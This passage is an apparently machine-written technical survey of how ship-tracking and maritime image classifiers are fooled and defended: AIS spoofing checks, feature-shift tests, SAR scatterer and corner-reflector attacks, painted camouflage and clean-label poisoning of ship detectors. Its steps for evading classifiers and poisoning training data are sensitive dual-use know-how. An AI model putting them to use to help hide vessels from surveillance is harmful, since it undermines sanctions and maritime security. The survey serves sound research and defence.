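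Investigators need evidence from outside the message to expose a careful false track. Global Fishing Watch compared the track of the tanker Tivy Gold in the Black Sea in early 2023 with images from Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite. Eleven images covered places where the ship claimed to be, and it appeared in none of them. The tankers in the investigation were around 180 metres long, a size this radar should detect easily. Even if it missed half of such ships, and each miss were independent, eleven misses in a row would happen about once in 2,000 times. Land antennas hundreds of miles from the tankers' claimed positions, well beyond radio range, also received their messages. This second check tests the signal itself and doesn't depend on what the message contains.

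Together, the missing echoes and the distant antennas are strong evidence that the broadcast positions were false. An investigator would also have to check nearby ships to find out whether a crew or a transmitter ashore was responsible, because interference strong enough to shift one tanker's reported position would normally shift its neighbours' positions too.

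## Inferring a ship's type from its track

The tests described so far mostly compare consecutive reports, whereas a type classifier predicts a ship's type from a whole trip. Some ships leave the type field of their AIS messages blank, and a vessel that smuggles or fishes illegally may declare a false type. If a ship declared as a freighter moves like a trawler, a coastguard has a reason to look more closely.

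### From positions to a predicted type

*Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks* (Nielsen, 2025) used eight days of Danish AIS data from January 2025, covering the waters around Bornholm. The raw files contain about 20 million rows a day. Simple models need the same number of inputs for every example, so the software first turns each trip into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features.

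1. Cleaning removes impossible speeds, positions far from Denmark, and reports from ships at anchor or in port.
2. Segmentation cuts a ship's track wherever it stays in one place for an hour or more. Each piece counts as a trip.
3. Feature extraction computes 31 values per trip. They include the highest, lowest and average speed, the same for course, the distance covered, the limits of latitude and longitude, and several measures of the ship's shape.
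4. Classification assigns the trip to one of five types: cargo, tanker, passenger, high-speed craft or fishing.

The shape measures come from four distances given in AIS messages, not from the ship's movement. The distances run from a reference point on the ship, usually an antenna on the bridge, to the bow ($A$), the stern ($B$) and the two sides ($C$ and $D$). The length is $L = A + B$, the width is $W = C + D$, and the "bridge position ratio" is $A/L$. A ship with its antenna 170 metres from the bow and 30 metres from the stern is 200 metres long and has a ratio of 0.85, so its bridge is near the stern. Some large container ships have two bridges with the antenna on the forward one, which gives a lower ratio.

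A random forest performed best of the models Nielsen tried. A decision tree classifies a trip through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the top speed exceeded 22 knots. A random forest trains many trees, each on a random sample of the examples, and takes their majority vote.

Nielsen had 1,910 trips and put all of each ship's trips into either the training set or the test set, so that the model could not score well by recognising ships from the training set. On the 382 test trips, the best forest was right 92.15% of the time. Naive Bayes, a much simpler model, was right 76.70% of the time, and answering "cargo" every time would have scored 52%.

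### What the 92% covers

In 26 of roughly 30 errors, the classifier confused cargo ships and tankers, which take much the same routes through the strait. This is a problem for a sanctions office, which most wants to find tankers. The classifier also can't detect a disguise that leaves the ship's type unchanged. The New Konk, a tanker, broadcast the identity of another tanker, the Mouson 328, so even a perfect type classifier's output would have matched the broadcast.

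The test set contained only 12 fishing trips, so the overall accuracy says little about fishing vessels.

The bridge position ratio was the most influential feature in the forest, so the track classifier relies heavily on dimensions somebody typed into the AIS equipment. Top speed was also important. Trip length and duration mattered less, partly because the study area is small and the freighters and tankers all cross it in about the same way. The software also sometimes failed to split tracks into separate trips. A ferry between Świnoujście and Trelleborg stopped for only 45 minutes in each port, so the software treated almost 16 hours of crossings as one trip.

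The ship types treated as correct in training and testing also came from AIS, so the 92% measures how often the model agrees with the type a ship declares. Nielsen then applied the model to ships that had left the type field blank on 31 January 2025, but had no independent record of their types. Ships that declare no type may well differ from those that do.

Accuracy near Bornholm may not carry over to other waters either. Nielsen cites Baeg and Hammond's study of all Danish waters, in which a random forest averaged 84%. In *Protocol before progress*, Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026) found a more drastic failure in the related task of predicting where a ship will be in an hour. When they trained a model on one side of a stretch of the US Gulf coast and tested it on the other, its average error rose from 2.2 to 24.6 km, because nearly all the test positions lay at longitudes absent from the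 training data. Nielsen's features also include absolute latitudes and longitudes, so a random forest trained around Bornholm could have similar trouble elsewhere.

### Shifting the features on purpose

These figures don't measure how well the classifier would perform on deliberately falsified data. Rowe, Lipow and colleagues (2024) at the US Naval Postgraduate School tried to measure that in *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data*. They used one week of AIS data from US coastal waters in December 2021, covering 23,787 ships. Of these, 8,197 barely moved or moved impossibly fast, which left 15,590 usable tracks.

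The researchers described each track by ten attributes and rescaled most of the numerical ones with a logistic function,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x-c)}}$$

which maps any value to between 0 and 1 and spreads out the differences near the centre $c$. For average speed, $c$ is 6 knots and the slope $s$ is 0.2, so 6 knots becomes 0.5 and 12 knots becomes 0.77.

They then trained nine fairly simple models and shifted eight of the attributes in steps of 0.1 towards the ends of their range. If $M$ is an attribute's maximum and $m$ its minimum, the scheme amounts to

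$$X' = \begin{cases} X + k(M - X) & \text{for } k \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 1 \\ X + k(X - m) & \text{for } k \text{ from } -1 \text{ to } 0 \end{cases}$$

The first bracket appears in the paper as $X - M$, which is probably a mistake because it would push values away from the maximum. An upward step of 0.1 changes an average speed of 12 knots to about 12.7, and a downward step of the same size changes it to about 10.6. At $k = 1$ every ship has the fastest ship's average speed, so the attribute no longer distinguishes between ships.

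The models reacted very differently:

- The random forest hardly changed. The worst that Rowe and colleagues could do was to lower its accuracy from 100% to 99.7%, with large downward shifts.
- Decision tables, which look up a ship's combination of values, were fairly robust overall. But shifting the average distance to the nearest port cost them nearly 90% of their accuracy in outlying cases.
- Naive Bayes did about 70% worse at one end of the scale than at the other.
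- Some shifts raised accuracy above its starting point, especially in the two Bayesian models.

Shifting two attributes at once was usually no more effective than shifting one, since the second shift could undo the first. Rowe and colleagues suggest that an adversary might exploit the irregular responses, but conclude that they "did not find any major vulnerabilities" in the methods. They also say that every model failed under large enough shifts, but that such shifts would be easy to notice. The claim that every model failed is hard to reconcile with the random forest's 99.7%.

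### A perfect score on familiar ships

The 100% accuracy with no shift is suspicious, because the same paper elsewhere reports 83.1% accuracy for identifying ship types, or 93.9% with cargo ships and tankers merged into one class. Rowe and colleagues probably made the shifted data from the training data, which would mean that, with no shift, the model was classifying ships whose types were already in its training data.

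A random forest can get those right without having learned anything general. Each tree trains on $n$ examples drawn at random, with repeats, from the $n$ available. The chance that a particular ship is among them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

If the forest's trees keep splitting until each final group contains a single ship type, every tree trained on a given ship will classify it correctly, and those trees form a majority. The forest would therefore score almost as well on its training data if the labels were shuffled before training. A modest shift in one attribute changes a tree's answer only if it crosses a threshold on the ship's path through that tree, so the majority vote often stays the same.

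A nearest-neighbour model, which gives a ship the type of the most similar training example, has the same advantage. A training ship's closest match is its own stored example, and this often remains true after a small shift. Random shifts affected this model less than any other except the random forest. The two models best able to memorise their examples therefore looked the most robust, as one would expect if the test partly measured memorisation.

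In a milder case, Nielsen balanced the classes by adding synthetic trips interpolated between real trips of the same rare type. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.2% in cross-validation, where the model trains on part of the training set and predicts the rest, but only from 90.84% to 92.15% on the separate test ships. The gains differed partly because balancing made the validation data easier, and probably also because near-copies of the same trips ended up on both sides of the split.

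In experiments by Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, larger models generally gained more from familiar ships. Letting the same vessels appear in training and test data cut prediction error by 23–25% for models with 7 to 8 million parameters, but by about 2% for a model with 0.43 million. Within one family of models, the reduction grew from 11% at 1.1 million parameters to 67% at 57.4 million. These models predict positions, not ship types. They were also trained on other stretches of the test ships' tracks, whereas Rowe and colleagues started from the same examples used in training.

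The labels are also somewhat circular. Rowe and colleagues gave ships of unknown type the most likely class according to their trained model, then included those ships in the final tests. The paper gives the number of such ships as around 80 in one place and 20% of a random sample in another, so it's unclear how much this raised the scores.

The experiment can't distinguish a robust random forest from one that has memorized its training examples, so none of this proves that the forest is fragile. Repeating the shifts on ships held out of training would show which it is, and would take fairly little work.

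### Shifts that nobody aimed

The second difficulty is that Rowe and colleagues moved the attributes along a fixed grid and did not search for the most damaging change. With eight attributes that can each go up, go down or stay put, there are 6,560 combinations that change at least one. Single shifts cover 16 of them and pairs another 112. In the earlier toy tanker example, the label flipped only when both features moved in one particular combination, so a grid of single shifts of that size would have missed it.

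The averages also hide weaknesses that the grid did reach. Each result gives the accuracy when every ship shifts by the same amount, but an attacker only has to fool the model about one ship and can choose the shift that suits it. Suppose half the ships change class at a shift of +0.3 and the other half at −0.3. A chart of the results would show 50% accuracy at both points, although every ship in the data has a shift that works. In general,

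$$\Pr[\text{right at every } k] \le \min_k \Pr[\text{right at } k]$$

where the left side is a worst-case accuracy of the kind discussed earlier. Rowe and colleagues could have computed it from the predictions they already had.

Their claim that large shifts are easy to notice holds only if someone knows the true value. If a 25-metre boat declares a length of 60 metres, the rescaled attribute shifts a long way, because the scale is centred on 30 metres. But 60 metres is an ordinary length for a ship, so nothing in the record looks wrong.

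### Changing a number, a message or a voyage

The experiment altered features after the software had computed them. A crew cannot alter those features directly, but it can broadcast different messages or sail differently, and the software then computes new features. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an adversary would have to make consistent changes along a whole track to avoid suspicion.

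Let $\phi(T)$ be the features computed from a track $T$ and its messages. A feature-level test can add any shift $\delta$ to $\phi(T)$, but a track-level deception needs a track $T'$ that somebody can broadcast or sail and for which $\phi(T') = \phi(T) + \delta$. Many shifts have no such track. If a ship makes more sharp accelerations, for example, its variation in speed would stay exactly the same only by coincidence. A feature-level test therefore includes some impossible deceptions, and a grid of single shifts also misses many that are possible.

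How hard a feature is to change depends on where it comes from. Rowe and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to see which attributes contributed most to predicting the type:

| Attribute | Weight | Where the value comes from | What could contradict a false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.16 | Typed in | Ship registers, satellite images |
| Width-to-length ratio | 0.89 | Typed in | Ship registers, satellite images |
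| Average speed | 0.68 | Navigation receiver, in every position report | Distance between positions, radar |
| Variation in speed | 0.44 | Navigation receiver, in every position report | Distance between positions, radar |
| Distance to nearest port | 0.29 | Reported positions | Radar, satellite images |
| Straight segments, accelerations, share of time tracked | 0.05, 0.04, 0.00 | Positions and times of reports | Radar, satellite images |

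The ratio's weight probably overstates its influence, because the ratio varies over a narrower range than the rescaled attributes. The weights come from the linear model, and the forest may rank the attributes differently. Still, the pattern agrees with Nielsen's, where a declared dimension also ranked first.

For those attributes, the consistency that Rowe and colleagues expected to protect the classifier takes no effort to maintain. A false length applies to the whole track and creates no jump or odd turn. In Nielsen's system, it would also carry through to every measure derived from it, since length, width, area, perimeter and three ratios all come from the same four numbers. Checking the dimensions against a register would expose a careless lie. A satellite image would expose a large one, but lengths measured from coarse images are too imprecise to expose a small one.

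Rowe and colleagues left two more attributes unshifted, the class of the AIS equipment (weight 0.59) and the kind of identity number the ship reports (weight 0.67). The second is another attribute a crew can alter.

Movement is harder to fake. If a crew broadcasts an invented track, the track has to pass tests for impossible speeds, positions on land and duplicates, and a radar or satellite may still detect the ship somewhere else. A crew that actually sails like another type of ship avoids these contradictions, but it can't do some of its own work, since a trawler, for example, can't fish while steaming in a straight line at a freighter's speed.

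Nobody seems to have measured how well type classifiers work on faked AIS signals. A useful test would hold out whole ships from training, change the fields that a dishonest crew would change, recompute the features, and score the predictions against ship types from a source other than AIS.

### Attacks on models of road traffic

Researchers have studied track-level attacks much more closely for cars than for ships. Self-driving systems use neural networks to predict where nearby vehicles will go, and an attacker can drive in a way that makes the prediction wrong.

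*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs only a yes-or-no answer to whether an altered track has fooled the model. The method starts with a track that fools the model, then moves it step by step towards the original, rejecting any step that would make the model stop being fooled. The final tracks differed from the originals by less than 0.45 metres, yet made the model predict a false manoeuvre, such as a turn by a car going straight, in 41–81% of attempts. Since the method needs no gradient, something similar could in principle work on a random forest, which doesn't have one.

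Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, dealt with the problem of impossible tracks. They altered the car's acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$ of its path, then recomputed its speed $v$ and heading $\theta$:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t \kappa_t\,\Delta t$$

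Limits on $a$ and $\kappa$ ensure that the car can drive the path. The same limits apply to the car's later motion, because an attack achieves little if it leaves the car unable to make the turn it was meant to conceal. A ship version would need rudder and engine limits, which are far tighter for a loaded tanker than for a patrol boat.

More elaborate networks aren't necessarily safer. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that FGSM raised the average error of predicted paths by about 1.0 to 1.5 metres, and affected a simple network about as much as a Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

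None of these attacks involves ships, and there appears to be no published equivalent from 2025 or 2026 for a neural model of ship tracks. The closest maritime work, *AIS-LLM* (2025), describes a neural system that predicts ship movements and flags anomalies, and tests it on tracks with artificial errors in position, speed or course. This is an easier test because the errors followed a list of known anomaly types and were not optimised against the model.

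The figures for cars shouldn't be applied directly to ships. A shift of 0.45 metres is smaller than the usual error of a satellite fix, and would have almost no effect on a feature such as average distance to port over a week. But a crew that falsifies its broadcasts has no reason to limit itself to such small shifts.

### Taking the type and the motion from different sensors

Comparing a ship's type with its track is more useful when the same crew can't fake both. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) points out that systems that make this comparison often take both from the same transponder. For ports that need to spot disguised uncrewed attack boats, the paper proposes using a shore camera to assign the type, radar to measure the motion, and software to check whether a vessel of that type normally moves that way.

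Nielsen's model has no class for naval vessels or dredgers, so it would label either as something else. Reifschneider avoids this by setting a normal range for each class and flagging anything that falls outside it.

In simulated attacks, boats disguised as pleasure craft headed straight for a target at 15 to 20 knots. A limit on closing speed, meaning how fast the boat approached the target, detected 94–95% of them, while a limit on speed alone detected about 12%. The type label added little, since using the same closing-speed limit for all classes lowered detection by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Several fitted statistical models did worse than the simple closing-speed limit.

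The attacker can still adapt, but only by changing how the boat actually moves. To stay within the limits for a pleasure craft, the boat would have to take at least 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles, compared with about 11 at the speed the study treats as fast for that class. The two limits together also raised false alarms on 4.9% of innocent approaches overall and 12.3% of those by real pleasure craft, the class an attacker would most plausibly imitate.

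These results are for threshold rules, and Reifschneider had no recordings of real attacks. The simulated approaches began with genuine AIS tracks and ended with computed ones, and they used AIS positions in place of radar data throughout. Real radar loses small boats among the waves and sometimes confuses neighbouring ones, so a port should expect more misses and more false alarms than these results show.

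## Altering a ship's appearance in radar and camera images

Radar and cameras can expose a false broadcast because they record the ship itself. But an owner can change what they record, for example by mounting metal that reflects radar or by repainting the hull. Nearly all research on fooling radar classifiers this way uses computer simulations, and most of it is about tanks and trucks, so its high success rates don't directly apply to ships.

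### How SAR turns echoes into an image

A synthetic aperture radar sends out thousands of pulses as its aircraft or satellite passes a scene, and records the echoes. Software then calculates where each echo came from.

The delay of an echo gives the distance. Lemeire, Law and colleagues, in *SAIPAS*, simulated an airborne radar whose pulses last 5 microseconds, which means that the echoes of two points less than 750 metres apart in range overlap. To separate them, the radar changes its frequency steadily during each pulse, and the software uses the frequency to tell which part of the pulse it is receiving. The smallest difference in distance it can resolve is

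$$\Delta r = \frac{c}{2B}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $B$ is the width of the band of frequencies in the pulse. With the simulated radar's 591 megahertz, that is about 25 centimetres.

The position along the flight path comes from the phase of the echo, meaning the point in its cycle at which the returning wave arrives. The radar's distance to each point on the ground shrinks as it approaches and grows as it flies on, and at this radar's wavelength of 3.1 centimetres every change of 1.6 centimetres takes the echo through a full cycle. Points at different places along the path therefore produce different sequences of phases. The software adds up the echoes so that those from one place reinforce each other and the rest mostly cancel, and repeats this for every place in the image. The resolution in this direction is

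$$\Delta x = \frac{\lambda}{4\sin(\varphi/2)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $\varphi$ is the angle through which the radar views the scene. An angle of 2.9° gives about 31 centimetres. At a distance of 4.5 kilometres, the aircraft covers that angle in some 230 metres of flight, and those 230 metres do the work of one enormous antenna, hence "synthetic aperture". The calculation assumes that nothing in the scene moves in the meantime.

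### Why a ship appears as a few bright points

Smooth steel reflects radar like a mirror, so most of a ship's hull and deck sends the pulse away from the satellite. Strong echoes come only from structures that send it back, such as the right angle between a deck and a wall, a round crane post, or an edge. In the image, the ship appears as a handful of bright points with much fainter areas between them.

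Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, use a standard model of this effect, which treats the total echo as the sum of the echoes from $N$ separate scatterers:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i$$

Each scatterer has seven parameters: its strength, two coordinates, its length and orientation, and two numbers for how its echo varies with frequency and viewing angle. A classifier trained on such images can use little besides the pattern of bright points. Adding a bright point can change its classification, but so can turning the ship, because different structures then face the radar.

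A corner reflector is a very efficient scatterer made of three metal plates joined at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. Suppose a pulse arrives travelling in the direction $(u, v, w)$, measured along the three edges. Each plate reverses one component, so after three bounces the pulse is travelling in the direction $(-u, -v, -w)$, straight back to the radar. A flat plate sends the pulse back only when it faces the radar exactly, but a corner reflector does so over a horizontal range of about 90°.

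Engineers measure the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section. For a corner with square plates of side $a$, seen from its best angle, the textbook formula is

$$\sigma = \frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}$$

At a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, a corner reflector with 30-centimetre plates has a radar cross-section of about 310 square metres. It returns as strong an echo as a metal sphere 20 metres across. Small boats carry reflectors so that larger ships notice them on radar.

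In a radar image with 10-metre pixels, a floating reflector can pass for a small boat, which may fill only two or three pixels. But a single reflector can't imitate the long streak of a large tanker, because a strong echo doesn't make an object look longer.

### Changing the pixels

The least realistic attacks alter the image file after the radar has produced it. Oveis, Meucci and colleagues, in *Advancing Radar Cybersecurity*, tested such an attack on images of real ships. They trained a network on 169 images each of bulk carriers, container ships and tankers from OpenSARShip, a collection of ship images cut from 41 Sentinel-1 satellite scenes. For the test they picked 120 images per class that the network had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. They then applied FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, with full knowledge of the network.

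Accuracy fell as the changes grew. The classifier put one ship in the correct class when each pixel could change by 0.01, in a second class at 0.02 and 0.04, and in the third from 0.06 upwards. An attacker who wants a tanker to pass specifically for a container ship would need a more precise method.

Pixel changes can also hide a ship from the detector, which runs before the classifier. In 2024, a digital attack cut the ship-detection accuracy of YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, by 29.0%, 29.9% and 32.3% on three datasets. A missed detection does more damage than a wrong class because the ship never reaches the later steps.

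Oveis and colleagues concede that the input to such a network is probably well protected, and suggest that attaching something to the ship would be more practical.

Ordinary image processing can also undo small pixel changes. Peng and colleagues tested this on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of ground vehicle that US military research agencies produced in the 1990s, at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Tiny changes computed with PGD, which repeats the FGSM step, fooled eight networks 42.4% of the time on average, with rates for individual networks ranging from 2.3% to 100%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced the average to 3.1%. The same filter was less effective against an attack that concentrates its changes locally, reducing its success rate only from 80.0% to 69.2%.

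### Adding scatterers to the scene

Peng and colleagues' own method changes the simulated scene instead of individual pixels. The attacker knows the classifier and the radar's viewing direction. The software places candidate scatterers at random, computes how each would appear in the image, and adjusts their strength, position and shape to increase the classifier's error. It stops when the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls below 10%. No scatterer may be brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle.

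On 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight networks had classified correctly, one scatterer fooled a network 53.7% of the time on average, two scatterers 77.1%, and three 87.2%. In one example, a network labelled a rocket launcher a tank with 97.43% confidence. The median filter that had almost entirely defeated the PGD attack only reduced a single scatterer's success rate to 40.1%, because a filter can't easily remove the scatterer's bright point without also removing the vehicle's own bright points.

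In a smaller test, a single scatterer succeeded 45.6% of the time at the normal brightness limit and 79.3% when it could exceed that limit by 1.5 decibels. Many systems scale each image so that its brightest pixel has a fixed value. One very bright scatterer then darkens everything else, so the vehicle can fade from the image even though it hasn't been altered.

The method has two physical problems. First, it lets scatterers sit in the vehicle's radar shadow, the dark area behind it that the pulses don't reach, where an object would return almost no echo. Second, it adds the scatterer's brightness to that of the original image. Peng and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to adding the radar signals, because the transform that forms the image is linear, but that is true only until the software discards the phase. Two echoes of equal strength in the same pixel can produce anything from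 double the strength to nothing, depending on whether their waves line up.

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, dealt with the shadow problem. They gave the software a reward for keeping each scatterer on the vehicle:

$$\max_{\Theta}\; L\big(F(X^{adv}), y\big) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's error on the altered image $X^{adv}$, $S$ is a score that drops steeply once a scatterer is off the vehicle, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $S$. Scatterers on the vehicle also have the advantage of moving with it. When Ye and colleagues removed every scatterer that was off the vehicle, their method clearly outperformed the earlier one.

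*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, gives exact figures. The AConvNet network, designed for MSTAR, correctly classified 97.3% of the unaltered images, 47.7% of those with one scatterer on the vehicle, 15.5% with two and 8.0% with three. The threat model again made the attack easier by assuming that the attacker knew the classifier and that the radar viewed a stationary vehicle from a fixed direction.

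MSTAR also makes these results hard to generalise. In the standard split that Peng and colleagues used, each of the ten classes contains only one vehicle, and the test images show that same vehicle from an angle only two degrees steeper or shallower than in training. The networks may have learned to recognise ten particular vehicles. A network that had to recognise tankers in general would rely on other features, and these experiments don't show whether it would be easier or harder to fool.

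### Reflectors that have to work from any direction

A scatterer tuned for one viewing direction is of limited use to an attacker who doesn't know when the radar will pass or from which side. Lemeire and colleagues looked for arrangements of scatterers that work from many directions. They still assumed the attacker knows the classifier and the radar's technical specifications, but not the viewing angles.

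They simulated four corner reflectors with 30-centimetre plates, facing four directions 90° apart so that one was always visible. The software then chose positions and tilts to maximise the classifier's average error over $N$ views:

$$\max_{\Theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f(I_n + R_n(\Theta)),\, y\big)$$

where $I_n$ is the real MSTAR image from angle $n$ and $R_n(\Theta)$ is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same angle. The physics was more detailed than in the earlier work. For each reflector, the simulation added up fifteen possible paths of the pulse, with one, two or three bounces, and passed the result through the same steps that form a real SAR image.

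The success rates against AConvNet varied with the number of reflectors and with what the attacker knew:

- Four reflectors fooled the network in 69.1% of the views it had previously classified correctly.
- Eight reflectors raised this to 82.2%, while three, which left gaps in the coverage, managed 40.7%.
- Four reflectors placed at random, still facing four directions, managed only 7.4%.
- One reflector reached 99.2% when the attacker knew the exact viewing angle, but this test used the same image for which the software had chosen the position. With an uncertainty of 45° either way, the rate was 47.3%.

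The 7.4% is perhaps the most useful figure for judging real reflectors. It suggests that merely attaching bright metal to a vehicle seldom changes its class, and that most of the effect depends on precise placement against a particular network. (This concerns reflectors added to a vehicle, not a decoy floating by itself.)

Lemeire and colleagues partly assumed how bright the reflectors would be. MSTAR images have no absolute scale, so they set a reflector's peak at half the average brightness of the vehicles' strongest points. They also ignored reflections between the vehicle and the reflectors, and didn't check whether the vehicle would block the radar's view of a reflector. They acknowledge these limits and state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR recognition system.

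| Attack | What the attacker knows or controls | Test images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes (Oveis and colleagues) | The classifier and the image file | Ships, from Sentinel-1 | Accuracy falls from 100% as the changes grow |
| Scatterers on the vehicle or in its shadow (Peng and colleagues) | The classifier and the viewing angle | MSTAR ground vehicles | 53.7% to 87.2% fooled |
| Scatterers on the vehicle only (Ye and colleagues) | The classifier and the viewing angle | MSTAR ground vehicles | AConvNet's accuracy falls from 97.3% to 8.0% with three |
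| Reflectors for all angles (Lemeire and colleagues) | The classifier and the radar's specifications | MSTAR ground vehicles | 69.1% fooled with four, 82.2% with eight |

The only attack in the table tested on ships is the one that needs access to the agency's computers.

### What the defences cost

Adversarial training adds altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Peng and colleagues trained AConvNet in three ways and compared its accuracy:

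| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training on scatterers lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.7 percentage points and made the network much more robust to scatterers, although three of them still caused misclassifications more than half the time. It also made the network considerably more vulnerable to PGD. Training on PGD did almost nothing against scatterers, so robustness to PGD isn't evidence of safety against reflectors. If an agency protects its computers well, the scatterer-trained network is the better choice, because an outsider can add metal to a ship but can't edit the image.

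Another defence leaves the class alone and flags images that seem unfamiliar. Ye and colleagues' 2024 paper uses a Bayesian neural network for this. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each of its weights, while a Bayesian one has a range of plausible values. The software draws weights from these ranges $T$ times, classifies the image with each draw, and measures how much the draws disagree:

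$$I \approx H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H(p_i)$$

$p_i$ is the set of class probabilities from draw $i$, and $H$ is entropy, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose half the draws give "tanker" a probability of 1 and the other half give "bulk carrier" a probability of 1. The average is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each single draw has an entropy of zero, so $I$ is 1 bit. If every draw gives 50–50, both terms are 1 bit and $I$ is zero. The ship is then hard to classify, but $I$ gives no sign that the image is unlike the network's training data.

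This method caught 66% to 86% of altered images, depending on the network and the number of scatterers, when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered ones. At a 20% false-alarm rate, it caught 81% to 92%. These false-alarm rates are high for surveillance. If 100 of 10,000 ship images contained added scatterers, the 10% setting would flag 66 to 86 of them along with 990 unaltered images, so about one in every 12 to 16 flagged images would be altered.

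The method also maps the pixels that most influenced the answer. This map showed 69% to 94% of the scatterers, which could speed up the analyst's work. But the scatterers in this test came from an attack that only tried to change the class. An attacker who knew about the uncertainty check could look for scatterers that change the class while keeping the draws in agreement, and the reported detection rates don't cover that case.

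Oveis and colleagues applied LIME to their ship images. This tool hides parts of an image to find out which ones a classifier relies on, and its explanations changed when the pixels did. The researchers warn that an attacker could steer the explanation towards irrelevant features and so give the analyst false confidence.

Their own defence takes a vote among three further networks and rejects the image unless at least two agree. This rejected 3% to 5% of the test images, and accuracy held up much better than with the original network alone. With only three classes, though, agreement between two networks is weak evidence, because three networks guessing at random would produce at least one matching pair 7 times out of 9. Requiring all three to agree gave the highest accuracy but rejected too many images to be practical. The attack was also aimed at the original network, so the test shows that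 alterations computed to fool one network often fail on others, but not how the vote would fare against an attack aimed at all three.

### Cameras and painted patterns

A ship's owner can alter its appearance more freely to a camera than to radar, because paint changes what a camera records but barely affects a radar echo. In work on adversarial camouflage for naval vessels published in 2019, researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment added computed patterned patches to images of frigates and got a trained classifier to label the frigates as civilian ships. They tested the patches only on photographs, not on a painted ship. In follow-up work they degraded the patches in various ways, and the more degraded patches fooled the classifier less often. Distance, haze and spray would degrade a painted pattern too.

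Lemeire and colleagues point out that an attacker has less need to hide changes in SAR images than in camera images, because people find SAR images hard to read. A strange coloured pattern on a frigate's side would deceive a classifier, but people would notice it.

Defenders have mostly used adversarial training here too. *RAFS-Net* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's gradients to generate altered ship images and trains the network on them. It reports a 9.1% gain in mean average precision on a benchmark of adversarial ship images. Average precision summarises what share of a detector's finds are correct as it is set to report more of them, and the mean is taken over the classes. The gain applies to the kinds of altered image in the benchmark. PGD training helped little against radar scatterers, so it would be rash to expect the same gain against a painted hull.

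A camera system can also be compromised during training, before it watches any ships. Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*, studied the detectors that crewless ships use to recognise buoys, kayaks and other vessels. Their attack is clean-label poisoning, a form of data poisoning in which the attacker slightly alters training images but leaves the labels correct. A person who checks that each picture of a kayak is labelled "kayak" therefore finds nothing wrong.

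The attack has four steps:

1. A clustering method groups similar-looking objects in the training images.
2. A second method, class activation mapping, shows which parts of an image contribute most to the network's answer.
3. The attacker makes small changes in those parts.
4. The developer trains the detector on the altered images and unknowingly builds in the error.

Ingle and colleagues tried this on YOLOv5, a later detector in the same family as YOLOv3, using the Singapore Marine Dataset, a set of ship and boat images. They report that accuracy fell considerably, especially for small and medium-sized vessels, and describe the scenario as hypothetical.

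The attacker has to get the altered images into the training set, typically by breaking into the systems that collect or store them. This is about as hard as reaching a coastguard's live images, but the attacker needs to succeed only once, and the damage lasts until somebody retrains the detector on clean data. An agency can limit the risk by keeping a small test set of images of known origin, stored separately from the training images. Testing the detector on this set would reveal a general drop in accuracy like the one Ingle and colleagues report, but might miss an error confined to one type of boat unless the set contains enough boats of that type.

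### Paint and reflectors in use

Navies altered the look of their ships long before AI classifiers existed. In the First World War, British and American ships carried "dazzle" patterns of contrasting stripes, meant to make it hard for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course. In 2023, satellite images showed that some Russian Black Sea Fleet warships, including the frigate Admiral Essen, had been painted dark at the bow and stern. The usual interpretation is that the pale middle section makes a ship look shorter from a distance, or like a different type.

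The British and American navies have used inflatable corner reflectors that float near a ship to draw radar-guided missiles away from it. In August 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence said that Russian forces had almost certainly placed pyramid-shaped reflectors in the Dnipro river beside two bridges near Kherson. The ministry thought they were probably meant to hide the bridges from SAR imagery and missile targeting equipment.

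No public evidence shows that an AI system was fooled in any of these cases. The inflatable decoys target a missile's radar, which follows a strong echo and can be fooled even if it uses no trained model. The dark paint could mislead a classifier, a drone operator watching a video feed, or neither. The reflectors near Kherson show only what their owners hoped to achieve, since analysts noticed them and the ministry announced them publicly.

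That doesn't prove that classifiers have resisted such tricks, because a navy whose classifier mistook a frigate for a freighter might not know, and would have good reason to keep quiet if it did. The published attacks compute exact positions or patterns to fool one known network, whereas navies are known to use large, crude changes that would also mislead a person. An agency that prepares only for computed attacks could miss these cruder deceptions.

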